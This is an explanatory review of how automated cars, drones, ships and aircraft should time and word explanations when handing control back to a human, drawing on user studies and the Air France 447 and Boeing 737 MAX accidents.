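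Du's experiment is only indirect evidence about handovers. In it, the car explained its own next move, and the person inside could simply listen. In a takeover the driver has to act, so an explanation just beforehand competes with looking and steering. The experiment is still a reason to tell drivers early about manoeuvres that the car will perform.

### Letting the driver ask

A participant in Wiehr and colleagues' study suggested that the car should give more information only to drivers who want it. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested that idea with 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants drove with two spoken assistants, both of which described the coming event. The proactive one gave the reason in the same message, while the on-demand one gave it only if the driver said "more information". For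 some participants everything the assistants said was accurate, and for the others only about two thirds was.

The clearest effects of on-demand delivery were on what participants thought of the assistant. They found the on-demand assistant more natural to talk to and thought it responded faster. Accuracy affected how they responded to takeover requests, which they were free to ignore. Those who heard only accurate information took over sooner than those who heard some errors, whichever assistant they had, and with the on-demand assistant they also complied more often.

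Even that preference is uncertain, because Taylor and colleagues gave everyone the proactive assistant on the first drive and the on-demand one on the second. By the second drive, participants had practised takeovers and were used to the simulator. The on-demand assistant may also have seemed faster because its first message was shorter.

In an urgent handover, asking for an explanation takes too long. Saying "more information" takes about a second and hearing a 25-word answer takes ten more, so the exchange lasts longer than the total time Mercedes-Benz allowed. A driver also has to suspect that something is missing before asking about it. Someone who thinks the car is following the vehicle in front has no reason to ask about lane markings. On-demand explanation suits the minutes before a planned handover or a quiet stretch of road after any handover, but the car should supply the trigger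 cue without being asked.

### Calculating the best moment

Most experiments compare explanations given at a few fixed moments. In *Efficiently Explained*, Bairy and Fränzle (2024) instead treat timing as a decision a computer can make second by second. Their example is a self-driving car that stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. The passenger may disregard an explanation that comes before they have noticed the junction, but if it comes too late, they have already started searching for the reason. Because both errors waste the passenger's mental effort, Bairy and Fränzle aim to find the moment that wastes the least.

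The calculation starts with a model of attention called SEEV, which psychologists developed to predict where pilots look in a cockpit:

probability of attention = salience − effort + expectancy × value

Salience is how noticeable a piece of information is, and effort is the physical work of getting it, such as turning one's head. Expectancy is how strongly the person expects something new to appear in a given place, and value is how useful it would be. The example lasts only a few seconds and concerns one place on the road, so Bairy and Fränzle hold salience, effort and value constant. Expectancy rises with every second, so the passenger becomes increasingly likely to start searching.

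Each second, the car either explains or stays silent, and the model assigns a mental workload to each choice. Listening to the explanation adds 0.3, and each remaining second after it adds 0.1. A second of silence adds 0.2 if the passenger isn't searching and 0.4 if they are. The model also includes the chance that the passenger works out the reason alone or that the situation resolves itself, after which there is nothing left to explain and no more workload is added.

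The cost of explaining now is therefore:

cost of explaining = 0.3 + 0.1 × seconds remaining

That comes to 1.3 with ten seconds to go and 0.6 with three. The penalty for waiting is harder to calculate because it depends on what the car does next. The program calculates it by working backwards, a method called backward induction. It finds the choice with the lower penalty for the last second, uses that result to do the same for the second before, and continues until it reaches the present.

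In the model, the best time to explain an event between five and 15 seconds away is three seconds before it happens. For events at least 16 seconds away, it is best to explain twice, two seconds after the start and again three seconds before the event. In the 2023 version, Bairy and Fränzle consider a car that has detected something ahead but can't yet tell whether it is a cyclist or a deer. If the event is at least ten seconds away, it is best to give the partial information early and complete it three seconds before the event. The 2024 program ran in less than a second for horizons of up to 20 seconds, so a car could in principle do the calculation while driving.

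The three-second answer depends heavily on the chosen costs, which Bairy and Fränzle call "educated guesses". In the simplest case, where the passenger never starts searching and nothing resolves itself, three seconds of silence cost 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as explaining with three seconds left. With less time, silence has the lower cost. If listening cost 0.5 instead of 0.3, as it easily could for a longer or more difficult explanation, the two choices would break even at five seconds.

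Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, then tested the model with a computer game. Seventeen people, with an average age of 44.7, steered a figure between three lanes to collect coins. A colour name appeared for two seconds to tell them which coins to collect, and they responded after 2.58 seconds on average. The researchers think this confirms the predicted three-second window.

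The game only weakly confirms the model. The model predicts when an explanation causes the least mental work, but the game measured how quickly people obeyed a one-word instruction. The researchers never gave the same cue at different times before an event, so they couldn't show that three seconds was better than two or six. Response times may also have depended on when a coin of the right colour appeared. An average of 2.58 seconds also implies that some responses took longer than three, so a system designed around that average would give slower people too little time.

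The model also needs changing before it could time a handover, because it minimises the effort of a passenger, who doesn't have to steer. If the "event" were the cones, the driver would hear the explanation 83 metres from them. Treating the takeover request as the event makes more sense. The car would then give its cue three seconds before the request, enough time for seven words. *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) has since extended the work to explanations in several steps and to cars with several passengers.

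### When the car should keep quiet

An assistant that explains everything immediately soon becomes a nuisance. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) placed 41 people in virtual reality as passengers in a driverless car. In one part of the session, the car announced all six events immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the importance of the event and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. The researchers had made these choices beforehand.

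On seven-point scales, passengers rated the selective version much lower for interruption (2.14 against 3.71) and somewhat higher for appropriateness (5.09 against 4.50). They trusted the two versions almost equally. They rated the selective version less useful (3.71 against 4.51), but the significant losses were all in events where the car gave no information. When the car gave the information 20 seconds late, it was about as useful as before and the interruption bothered people less.

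Roadworks were one of the events that the selective version did not announce. The passengers were watching the road and could see the roadworks, and they considered silence about as appropriate as speech. Even so, their ratings of usefulness fell from 3.85 to 2.51. Some participants explained that an announcement showed them that the car had noticed the hazard, which silence did not. People who already trusted automated cars were much happier with the selective version than people who didn't, which suggests that one setting won't suit everyone.

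A car that is handing over control must ask the driver to take over immediately. It might be able to give the reason 20 seconds later, since the reason is usually still useful after the hazard has gone. But these participants were passengers aged 19 to 30 who didn't have to steer, and a driver 20 seconds into a takeover may not be as ready to listen.

The best time for an explanation probably depends more on the road than on the number of seconds. *ProVoice* (2026) describes a data set in which Semmens and colleagues collected drivers' own assessments of 2,734 interruptions. Drivers were more stressed and less available just before junctions and roundabouts, and more receptive when cruising straight ahead in light traffic. Handovers tend to happen in places where drivers are less available, so the quiet stretch before roadworks is a better time to explain than the merge itself, as long as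 the car has advance information about the roadworks.

### Hazards that the car can't foresee

A car can explain a hazard early only if it can predict the hazard. Wiehr and colleagues programmed their simulated car with thirty seconds' warning of each hazard. They propose planning software that would make such predictions in a real car, but their experiment didn't test it. They also concede that no car can predict thirty seconds ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light or suddenly start driving differently.

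The example of the swerving red car shows the difficulty. The explanation mentions three lane changes in the last ten seconds, so the automated car must have tracked the red car for about ten seconds before it could give that explanation. If the swerving had started 20 seconds before the roadworks, the automated car would have had its evidence only ten seconds before them, and the 35-word explanation would have ended four seconds too late.

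Mapped roadworks, motorway exits and the edge of the area where the system may operate are easier cases, because the car can give the driver early notice of them and should do so.

In many places, such as a stretch of road with worn markings, trouble is likely but not certain. Lu and colleagues' monitoring request is useful here because the car can issue it before a problem is certain. It asks the driver to watch the road, and a takeover request follows only if the problem materialises. The drawback is false alarms. A driver who has put down a book ten times for nothing may not do so the eleventh time, and an hour-long experiment is unlikely to reveal this. Stating both the reason and the uncertainty might help, as in "worn markings ahead, may need you".

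Wiehr and colleagues suggest that cars warn one another of sudden hazards. The first car to meet a swerving driver, for example, has time to give its own driver only a short cue. But it can alert the cars behind, which can then give their drivers thirty seconds' notice, if enough owners have agreed to share what their cars detect.

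## What should the explanation say, and what should it leave out?

A message sent with a takeover request has room for about six words, so the designer has to decide which facts the driver hears. In the roadworks example, the message could mention the missing lane markings, the cones, the unmapped closure, the software's need for painted lines, the car's speed or the lorry alongside on the left. Nearly all of these facts help to explain the handover or what makes it difficult.

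When people explain something to each other, they also choose what to say and what to leave out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people do this. Miller found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, expect to hear one or two causes, and treat the explanation as part of a conversation. Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI ignored this work and relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

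### Choosing the cause

Someone who asks a "why" question usually has an unspoken alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil, and the right answer depends on it. Suppose a driver asks why the car is handing over control. If they expected it to keep going as it has for the past hour, the answer is that the lane markings end. If they expected it to stop and wait, the answer is that stopping on a motorway is dangerous. If they expected an earlier warning, the answer is that the closure wasn't on the map. These answers are contrastive explanations, and each would puzzle a driver who had a different foil in mind.

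Contrastive explanations are also easier for the car to produce. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, in *Explainable AI* (2017), cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive question often needs a shorter answer than a full causal account, because the explainer only has to identify the difference between two cases. The car doesn't have to list everything it needs in order to steer. There is some evidence that people find this kind of answer clearer. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), report a study by Omeiza and colleagues in which "why not" explanations helped participants' understanding the most.

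A driver looking up from a book hasn't asked a question, so the system has to assume a foil, the alternative the driver would compare its decision with. A reasonable choice is that the car would carry on, since it was already doing so.

Even with the foil settled, several causes may remain, and people tend to pick the abnormal one. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the example of a train that derails on a bent rail. The train's speed and weight were also necessary for the accident, but trains run at that speed and weight every day, so people say the rail caused it. The psychologist Denis Hilton built an account of everyday explanation on this preference. In 1988, Germund Hesslow connected it with contrast, arguing that people select whatever distinguishes the case in front of them from the one they are comparing it with, which is often the normal case. At the roadworks,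 the closure is new, while the car's speed, the traffic and the software's need for painted lines are the same as they were a kilometre earlier.

Hilton also argued in 1990 that explanations have to follow the rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. By these rules, the car should leave out its speed, which the driver can see, and the name of the software module that failed, which the driver can't use. It should also avoid "operational design domain exceeded", which is accurate but means nothing to most drivers.

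Together, these principles give a message like "Roadworks ahead, no lane markings." It has five words, takes two seconds to say, and names both the abnormal event and the difference that affects the car.

### What a causal account leaves out

The message doesn't mention the lorry, which is the first thing the driver needs to know about before changing lanes. A strictly causal account leaves it out because a lorry on a motorway is normal and this one didn't cause the handover.

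Human-factors researchers start from the driver's task, so they would include it. Earl Wiener, who studied airline pilots in the automated cockpits of the 1980s, reported that they often asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned a similar idea into a model of transparency, meaning how much a system discloses about itself. The model's three levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

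| Level of awareness | Pilot's question | What the system discloses | At the roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is it doing? | Its current state, goals and actions | The car is handing over control because the lane is closed. |
| Comprehension | Why is it doing that? | Its reasoning and the limits it works within | The car can't steer without lane markings. |
| Projection | What will it do next? | What it expects to happen, and how certain it is | Automatic steering will stop in seven seconds, and the lorry will reach the gap when the car does. |

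Authors use different vocabulary. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) uses "transparency" for disclosing information and "explainability" for clarifying it. By that definition, a display of nearby vehicles is transparent, but it is not an explanation until someone connects the vehicles with the handover.

Researchers in both traditions advise designers to leave out raw data, include a reason, and suit the message to the listener, but they disagree about what the reason is for. Cognitive scientists mostly study people who want to understand something that has already happened, while a driver has to act within a few seconds. In its guidelines on explanation and AI, CREST, a British research centre on security threats, recommends that explanations include relevant causes and, where necessary, information that people can act on, though a six-word message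 may not have room for both.

When experienced drivers explain their own driving, they seem to combine what they perceived, what it meant for the manoeuvre and what might happen next. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations of 2,050 events from 35 drivers around Brisbane, some during the drive and some afterwards while the drivers watched a video. Of the explanations given on the road, 89 percent mentioned something the driver had perceived, 94 percent said what it meant for the manoeuvre, and 69 percent anticipated what might happen next. Most contained all three, in a median of only 13 words. The figure for anticipation is the least certain. When three annotators labelled the same sample, two found anticipation in 60 and 72 percent of the explanations, and the third in 13 percent. The drivers were also describing actions they had already chosen, to a researcher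 in the passenger seat, so they were not under the same pressure as someone taking over.

Grice's rule of relevance can reconcile the two traditions. If the purpose of the conversation is to get the car safely past the cones, the lorry is relevant even though it caused nothing. The message then becomes "Lane closed, lorry on left", with a sound and an icon to request the takeover. The car can mention the missing markings in an earlier notice or a later explanation. But listeners assume that a speaker has mentioned everything important, so a driver who hears about a lorry on the left may conclude that nothing else is close. The car should therefore name a single hazard only if it has checked for others.

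### Does giving a reason help?

*Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), by Koo, Kwac and colleagues, reports the most cited experiment on this question. Sixty-four people drove a simulator that sometimes braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. Just before braking, the car gave some of them a "how" message about its action ("The car is braking"), some a "why" message about the cause ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both. Drivers preferred "why" messages and drove better with them, while "how" messages alone led to poor driving. According to *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, drivers who heard only "how" tried to take back control without understanding why the car was acting. The combined message led to the safest driving, but drivers found it the most demanding and had more negative feelings about it.

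In that experiment the car was taking control from the driver. *Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied a Level 3 car asking the driver to take over. It compared messages that gave the reason for the request, the car's next action, or both. Messages that included the next action made the system seem easier to use and more useful. This fits the human-factors view that the driver needs a prediction as well as a cause. However, these are opinions about the system, and *Investigating Explanations* points out that neither experiment directly showed that the messages improved situation awareness.

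In an online experiment reported in *Investigating Explanations*, participants watched six short videos of an automated car doing something unexpected, such as stopping for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The researchers paused each video to test all three levels of awareness, for a maximum score of 18 points. Participants who received any kind of explanation scored higher than those who received none, but scores did not differ significantly between the three levels of explanation, from perception to projection.

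Trust was highest when the explanation covered perception and comprehension ("Running pedestrian detected", "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street") and lower when the researchers added a projection ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). They suggest the projection was redundant because people had already worked out the risk from the second message. The percentage may also have put people off. Miller found that probabilities make less satisfying explanations than causes do, and a driver can't do much with the difference between 80 and 90 percent. However, mental workload was higher when the explanation covered perception and comprehension than when it covered perception alone, and nobody in this experiment had to take over.

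Colley and colleagues tested messages for a handover very like the roadworks example. In Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, 225 people in nine groups watched a video from inside a car travelling at about 100 km/h towards a construction site. The request came 11 seconds before the end. One group got no request at all. The others saw a bare request, a request with the reason ("Roadwork ahead"), a display of data such as the speed limit and distance, or that display with important objects highlighted in the scene. Half of these groups also heard a spoken version. Afterwards everyone answered four questions about what they had seen, and the average scores out of four were:

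| What the car showed | Screen only | Screen and speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | – |
| Request | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Request and reason | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Request and data | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Request, data and highlighting | 1.72 | 1.84 |

Giving the reason for the takeover made almost no difference to the scores. Only 8 percent of the people who saw the reason on the screen could give the speed limit at the roadworks, compared with 64 percent of those whose screen displayed the speed limit. Colley and colleagues conclude that a car need only signal that the driver must take over.

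That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The questions covered the number of workers on the site, the speed limit, whether the car had passed a lorry and the colour of the vehicle in front. Such a test favours messages that contain the answers. "Roadwork ahead" isn't meant to convey those details, and a driver could merge safely without knowing any of them. Participants were also told to watch the whole ride attentively, which probably explains why people who got no request scored as well as almost anyone. A driver absorbed in a book would have more to gain from the message. The longest spoken message may also have been confusing, because it put the roadworks a mile away when the car, at its original speed, would travel less than a fifth of a mile in the remaining 11 seconds.

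Colley and colleagues make a stronger argument against very detailed messages. A car that could detect and describe everything relevant at the roadworks could perhaps drive through them without handing over. The designer should therefore expect gaps in the car's information. Colley and colleagues suggest that directing the driver's attention to an area, such as a mirror, is less prone to error than describing what is there.

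Giving a reason can also slow the takeover. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which adding the word "Fog" to the alert made drivers slower to take over but more comfortable. In *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024) note that drivers in that experiment could respond correctly without understanding the situation. The explanation therefore had little chance to show a benefit.

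### When the cause suggests the wrong action

Gundappa and colleagues gave people a decision in which understanding did matter. They recruited 400 people online, with no drone experience required, and showed each of them ten videos from a drone's camera. In each video, the drone got into trouble after 20 to 30 seconds and requested help. The participant had ten seconds to assess the situation, then seven to choose one of six actions, such as going up, going left or landing immediately. In one scenario, the drone was flying near a mountain in strong wind. The right choice was to descend, because the wind was stronger higher up, but someone watching only the camera picture might steer up to clear the mountain.

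Participants who heard only beeps chose correctly 48.7 percent of the time across all 20 scenarios. The figure was 51.3 percent for those who also saw the relevant icons light up, such as those for wind and altitude, and 57.3 percent for those who got beeps, icons and a spoken explanation. This third group also felt more certain that they had recognised the problem than the group with only beeps did. Neither the icons nor the speech made decisions faster, and the average was about three seconds in every group.

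The researchers then dropped seven scenarios and ran their statistical tests only on the other 13, where accuracy was 48.7 percent with beeps, 56.9 percent with icons, and 67.6 percent with speech and icons. In two of the dropped scenarios, the landing options were unclear. In the other five, the drone had a broken camera or propeller, an obstacle was in its path, and landing was impossible. Many people understood that the drone was damaged but chose to land it, even though an icon showed that landing was impossible. The system had neither highlighted nor mentioned this, because it wasn't part of the cause.

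Gundappa and colleagues reasonably argue that the message succeeded in these cases, since people noticed the damage. But the dropped scenarios may be the most useful part of the experiment for someone designing a handover. The published averages imply that accuracy in those seven scenarios fell from about 49 percent with beeps to 41 percent with icons and 38 percent with speech and icons. The 49 percent figure is uncertain because the paper gives the same baseline for both sets of scenarios. A true explanation apparently made people's decisions worse when it suggested an obvious action that was impossible.

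The remedy would be to mention whatever rules out the obvious response, as in "Propeller damaged, can't land here." The roadworks message should mention the lorry for the same reason, since the obvious response to a closed lane is to move into the next one. Some participants asked for a hint about the solution, and the researchers suggest that a system unable to choose between several actions could list them with their advantages. That seems practical for a drone that can hover for a minute, but much less so for a vehicle travelling at 28 metres a second.

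### Comparing alternatives at sea

Ships often leave enough time for a proper contrastive explanation. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built one for a collision-avoidance system that proposes a manoeuvre and asks an officer to approve it or take over. The system gives every possible route a cost, which is the sum of separate costs for collision risk, breaking the navigation rules, leaving the planned route and so on, and proposes the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the program compares that route with an alternative and picks out one item:

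explanation = the cost on which the proposed route improves most over the alternative

Suppose the program gives turning to starboard a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the route, and gives holding course penalties of 12 and 0. It chooses the turn because the total is lower, 7 against 12. It explains the choice by the collision risk, which it states as the distance at which the two vessels will pass, since an officer can use that figure.

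This calculation follows Miller's advice by selecting a single cause by contrast with a foil. It also shows a weakness in that advice. The program considers only the factors on which its own choice does better, so the explanation never mentions the 5-point penalty for leaving the route. An officer deciding whether to overrule the system needs to know the disadvantages too.

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced deck officers, each of whom judged four simulated encounters. The officers found them useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare with. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload. In a simple encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanation because the route on the chart was clear enough. Another thought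 explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

In the encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four participants rejected the system's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose the alternative route on the display themselves, even though it would break a navigation rule. The explanation compared the two routes on the criteria the system uses to score them, and none of those criteria covers what an officer can agree with another ship.

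With four participants and no comparison group, the study can show that officers are interested, but not that they supervise better. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, and Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty. For now, the sensible design is probably to let the officer request a comparison when an encounter is complicated, as Jose and colleagues propose for future work.

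### Speech, icons and vibration

A driver who is reading may miss an icon, and a spoken message takes time to finish. Colley and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which some drivers crashed because they waited for an auditory warning to end before taking control.

The experimental results are mixed on whether speech improves understanding. It helped the drone operators and slightly raised awareness scores in *Investigating Explanations*, but it made no consistent difference in Colley and colleagues' roadworks video. One possible reason is that the drone operators had about ten icons to watch and could learn from speech which ones mattered, while people watching a road through a windscreen already knew where to look.

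*Investigating Explanations* found that people were less satisfied with the longest explanation when they had to read it, and that hearing it spoken made it more acceptable. Shortening the wording may not help much. Gundappa and colleagues compared "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" with "Strong wind! High altitude!" The fragments saved about a second of speech, but people decided no faster. They also chose correctly slightly less often, though that difference was not statistically significant.

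Speech is no help to a driver who can't hear it. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested requests without sound on 40 people in a simulator. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, to simulate hearing loss. A construction zone blocked the middle lane of a motorway, and the driver had to brake and then move left or right, avoiding vehicles coming up from behind. The request was an icon, a vibration in the seat, or both, and it had one of three kinds of content:

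- a simple alert, with a red circle or a vibration across the middle of the seat
- an instruction, with an arrow or a vibration pattern pointing to the safer lane
- information, with a picture or a vibration pattern showing the side on which another vehicle was approaching

Drivers first touched the controls after 1.38 seconds when they got both an icon and a vibration, compared with 1.61 seconds for the icon alone and 1.65 for the vibration alone. They reacted fastest to simple alerts, taking 1.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 for information about the other vehicle and 1.61 for instructions. But simple alerts also led to rougher driving. Among drivers who got both the icon and the vibration, peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s² after a simple alert, 8.1 after an instruction and 7.6 after information.

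At 60 mph, the car travelled about three and a half metres in the extra 0.13 seconds that drivers needed when given information. They also made a noticeably smoother manoeuvre, which seems worth the delay unless the obstacle is very close. The result also supports mentioning the lorry, since the information in this experiment was that kind of fact. Telling drivers which way to go had no clear advantage over telling them where the danger was. An instruction given only by vibration was by far the worst option, with drivers taking 2.94 seconds to begin steering. They had only just learned the vibration patterns and may have had to translate them before acting.

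In Chu and colleagues' experiment, drivers with and without simulated hearing loss performed about equally well, but with 20 people in each group it could easily have missed a small difference. Earplugs also can't reproduce the habits of someone who has been deaf for years, such as checking the mirrors more often, so the experiment needs to be repeated with deaf drivers. A car that gives its trigger cue only in speech leaves those drivers with a bare alert. Until the experiment is repeated, an icon with a seat vibration looks like the best available substitute.

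### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, describes a handover in which the pilots received many messages but no explanation.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed measurements no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to take over.

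An alarm and a message indicated that the autopilot was off. Other messages indicated that the automatic thrust was off, that the flight controls had switched to a mode with less protection against stalling, and that several systems that rely on airspeed had faults. These were all effects of the same problem, but according to the BEA, none of the messages that appeared before the stall helped the crew identify it. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit did not clearly display this, which the BEA lists among the contributing factors. By the standards of Hilton or Miller, the display listed the consequences and left out the one abnormal cause.

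The pilots noticed part of the cause. About ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said that they had lost the speeds. But they never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which at that altitude meant holding the nose about five degrees up and setting climb thrust. The pilot flying raised the nose beyond ten degrees, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

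A synthetic voice then repeated the word "stall", and the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. Later, when the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. The pilots could easily have taken the silence to mean that they were recovering. At times the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, also indicated a climb. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handover.

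The BEA recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect this kind of inconsistency, to help crews understand the situation. It also asked for reviews of the stall warning at very low speeds and of the flight director's behaviour during a stall, and for a study of when a visual indication should accompany the audible stall warning. Other recommendations concerned training, because the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

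A message such as "Airspeed unreliable: pitch five degrees, climb thrust" would have connected the two things that the pilots failed to connect. It could also have spared one of them from reading out secondary faults while the other was pulling the nose up. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely without such a message, so its absence alone can't explain the accident. A message would not have given the pilots practice in handling the aircraft, and their lack of response to the stall warning suggests that people under enough stress may not take in even a correct and explicit message. A better explanation would have had its best chance of helping before the continuous stall warning began, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

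## How should the explanation fit what the person already believes about the system?

The message "lane markings end ahead" can be enough for one driver and useless to another, depending on how each thinks the car works. A designer can fit the message to the driver's beliefs, or correct those beliefs before the next handover. So far, correcting them beforehand has better experimental evidence.

### Where mental models come from

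People form a mental model of a machine by using it, by reading or hearing about it, and by assuming it resembles machines they already know. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that these models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices, and keep superstitious habits that take little effort.

Ordinary driving does little to correct a driver's wrong model of the system. On an open motorway, the painted lines, the map and the vehicle in front all indicate the same path, so a driver who thinks the car follows the vehicle in front may see nothing to contradict that belief for months. Roadworks may be the first place where the belief leads to a wrong prediction, and the driver then has only seconds to notice the mistake.

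An explanation therefore has to correct false beliefs as well as fill gaps. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) makes this point about robots whose model of the state of the world differs from the user's. At the roadworks, a driver who falsely believes that the car follows the vehicle in front can accept the message "no lane markings" and keep that belief, because the message doesn't contradict it.

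### Mode confusion

Many machines have modes, which are settings that change what a control does. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as an action that suits one mode but is carried out in another. On early automated systems, the mode changed only when the operator changed it. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly the aircraft from take-off to landing, can also change mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or nears an unsafe condition. Pilots therefore need "mode awareness", the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

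Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude programmed earlier. In that phase of flight, the selection also activated a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to power up from idle and prevent the crash.

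Sarter and Woods used a simulator to test twenty airline pilots' knowledge of the automation in several situations. During an aborted take-off, 65 percent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots managed the automation completely correctly, and one of those was following standard procedure without understanding why. When air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach quickly, most knew only one of the several ways to do so. Fourteen also thought at least one inappropriate way was correct.

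Some pilots correctly described the take-off modes in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge during take-off. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. They blame mode confusion partly on "buggy" mental models and partly on displays that are hard to interpret. On one display, a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as a descent at 2.5 degrees.

An explanation that only names the current mode can leave other misunderstandings uncorrected. According to *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, people may misidentify the mode, misunderstand how the machine behaves in it, or fail to predict what it will do. A driver who sees "Level 2" on the dashboard may still not realize that the car might reach the roadworks without asking them to take over.

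### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots are worse off when they don't know a function exists. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the crew struggled against a function that neither their manuals nor their training had mentioned.

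The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS partly so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessor and pilots would need no new simulator training. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, it adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

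On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. The captain raised the nose with the electric trim switches, which reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. The captain kept countering it and held the altitude, then gave control to the first officer without mentioning that he would need to trim repeatedly. The first officer trimmed too little and was eventually pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force while the aircraft descended. Lion Air's procedures did not require the captain to describe how the aircraft was handling.

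Experience with older 737s could also have misled a crew. Pilots of those aircraft expected a message if the two angle sensors disagreed, so they could easily have taken its absence as evidence that the sensors agreed. On this MAX, the message was missing because Boeing's software had wrongly tied it to an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They had no training on MCAS either, but they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. This crew pulled on the control column that quickly, but took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. They also had help, because an engineer had briefed the captain about a recent sensor replacement, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was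 diving.

Their success suggests that pilots could survive the fault without a full account of MCAS, but they had to connect the aircraft's behaviour with the procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", in which the tail surface moves when it shouldn't. KNKT found that nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the two. A short message such as "Automatic nose-down trim, use cutout switches" might have done so. KNKT also found weaknesses in maintenance, crew coordination and the first officer's training, so the missing knowledge was only part of the cause.

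After the crash, Boeing issued a bulletin that emphasised the runaway-stabiliser procedure. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the investigation concluded that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training, which would mean that the bulletin was not enough.

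A system needs less explanation when it behaves more as people already expect. Boeing later changed MCAS itself, as well as the manuals and training. The revised MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes too hard for pilots to override with the control column.

### Surprise at the car and surprise at the road

MCAS surprised pilots because of what the aircraft did. In a car, the road can also surprise the driver. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) calls surprise at the system a "mental model mismatch", as when a driver expects the car to manage roadworks but it can't. It calls surprise at the scene a "cognitive schema violation", as when a driver sees a mattress on the motorway or a horse crossing a junction.

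These drivers need different explanations. The driver at the roadworks needs to know about a limit of the car, such as "can't steer without lane markings". The driver looking at the mattress needs to know what the object is, what it means for the next few seconds, and why the car reacted to it. A message about the car's limits would leave that driver wondering what was in the road. If a driver has already seen the cones, "cones ahead" doesn't explain why the car can't get past them.

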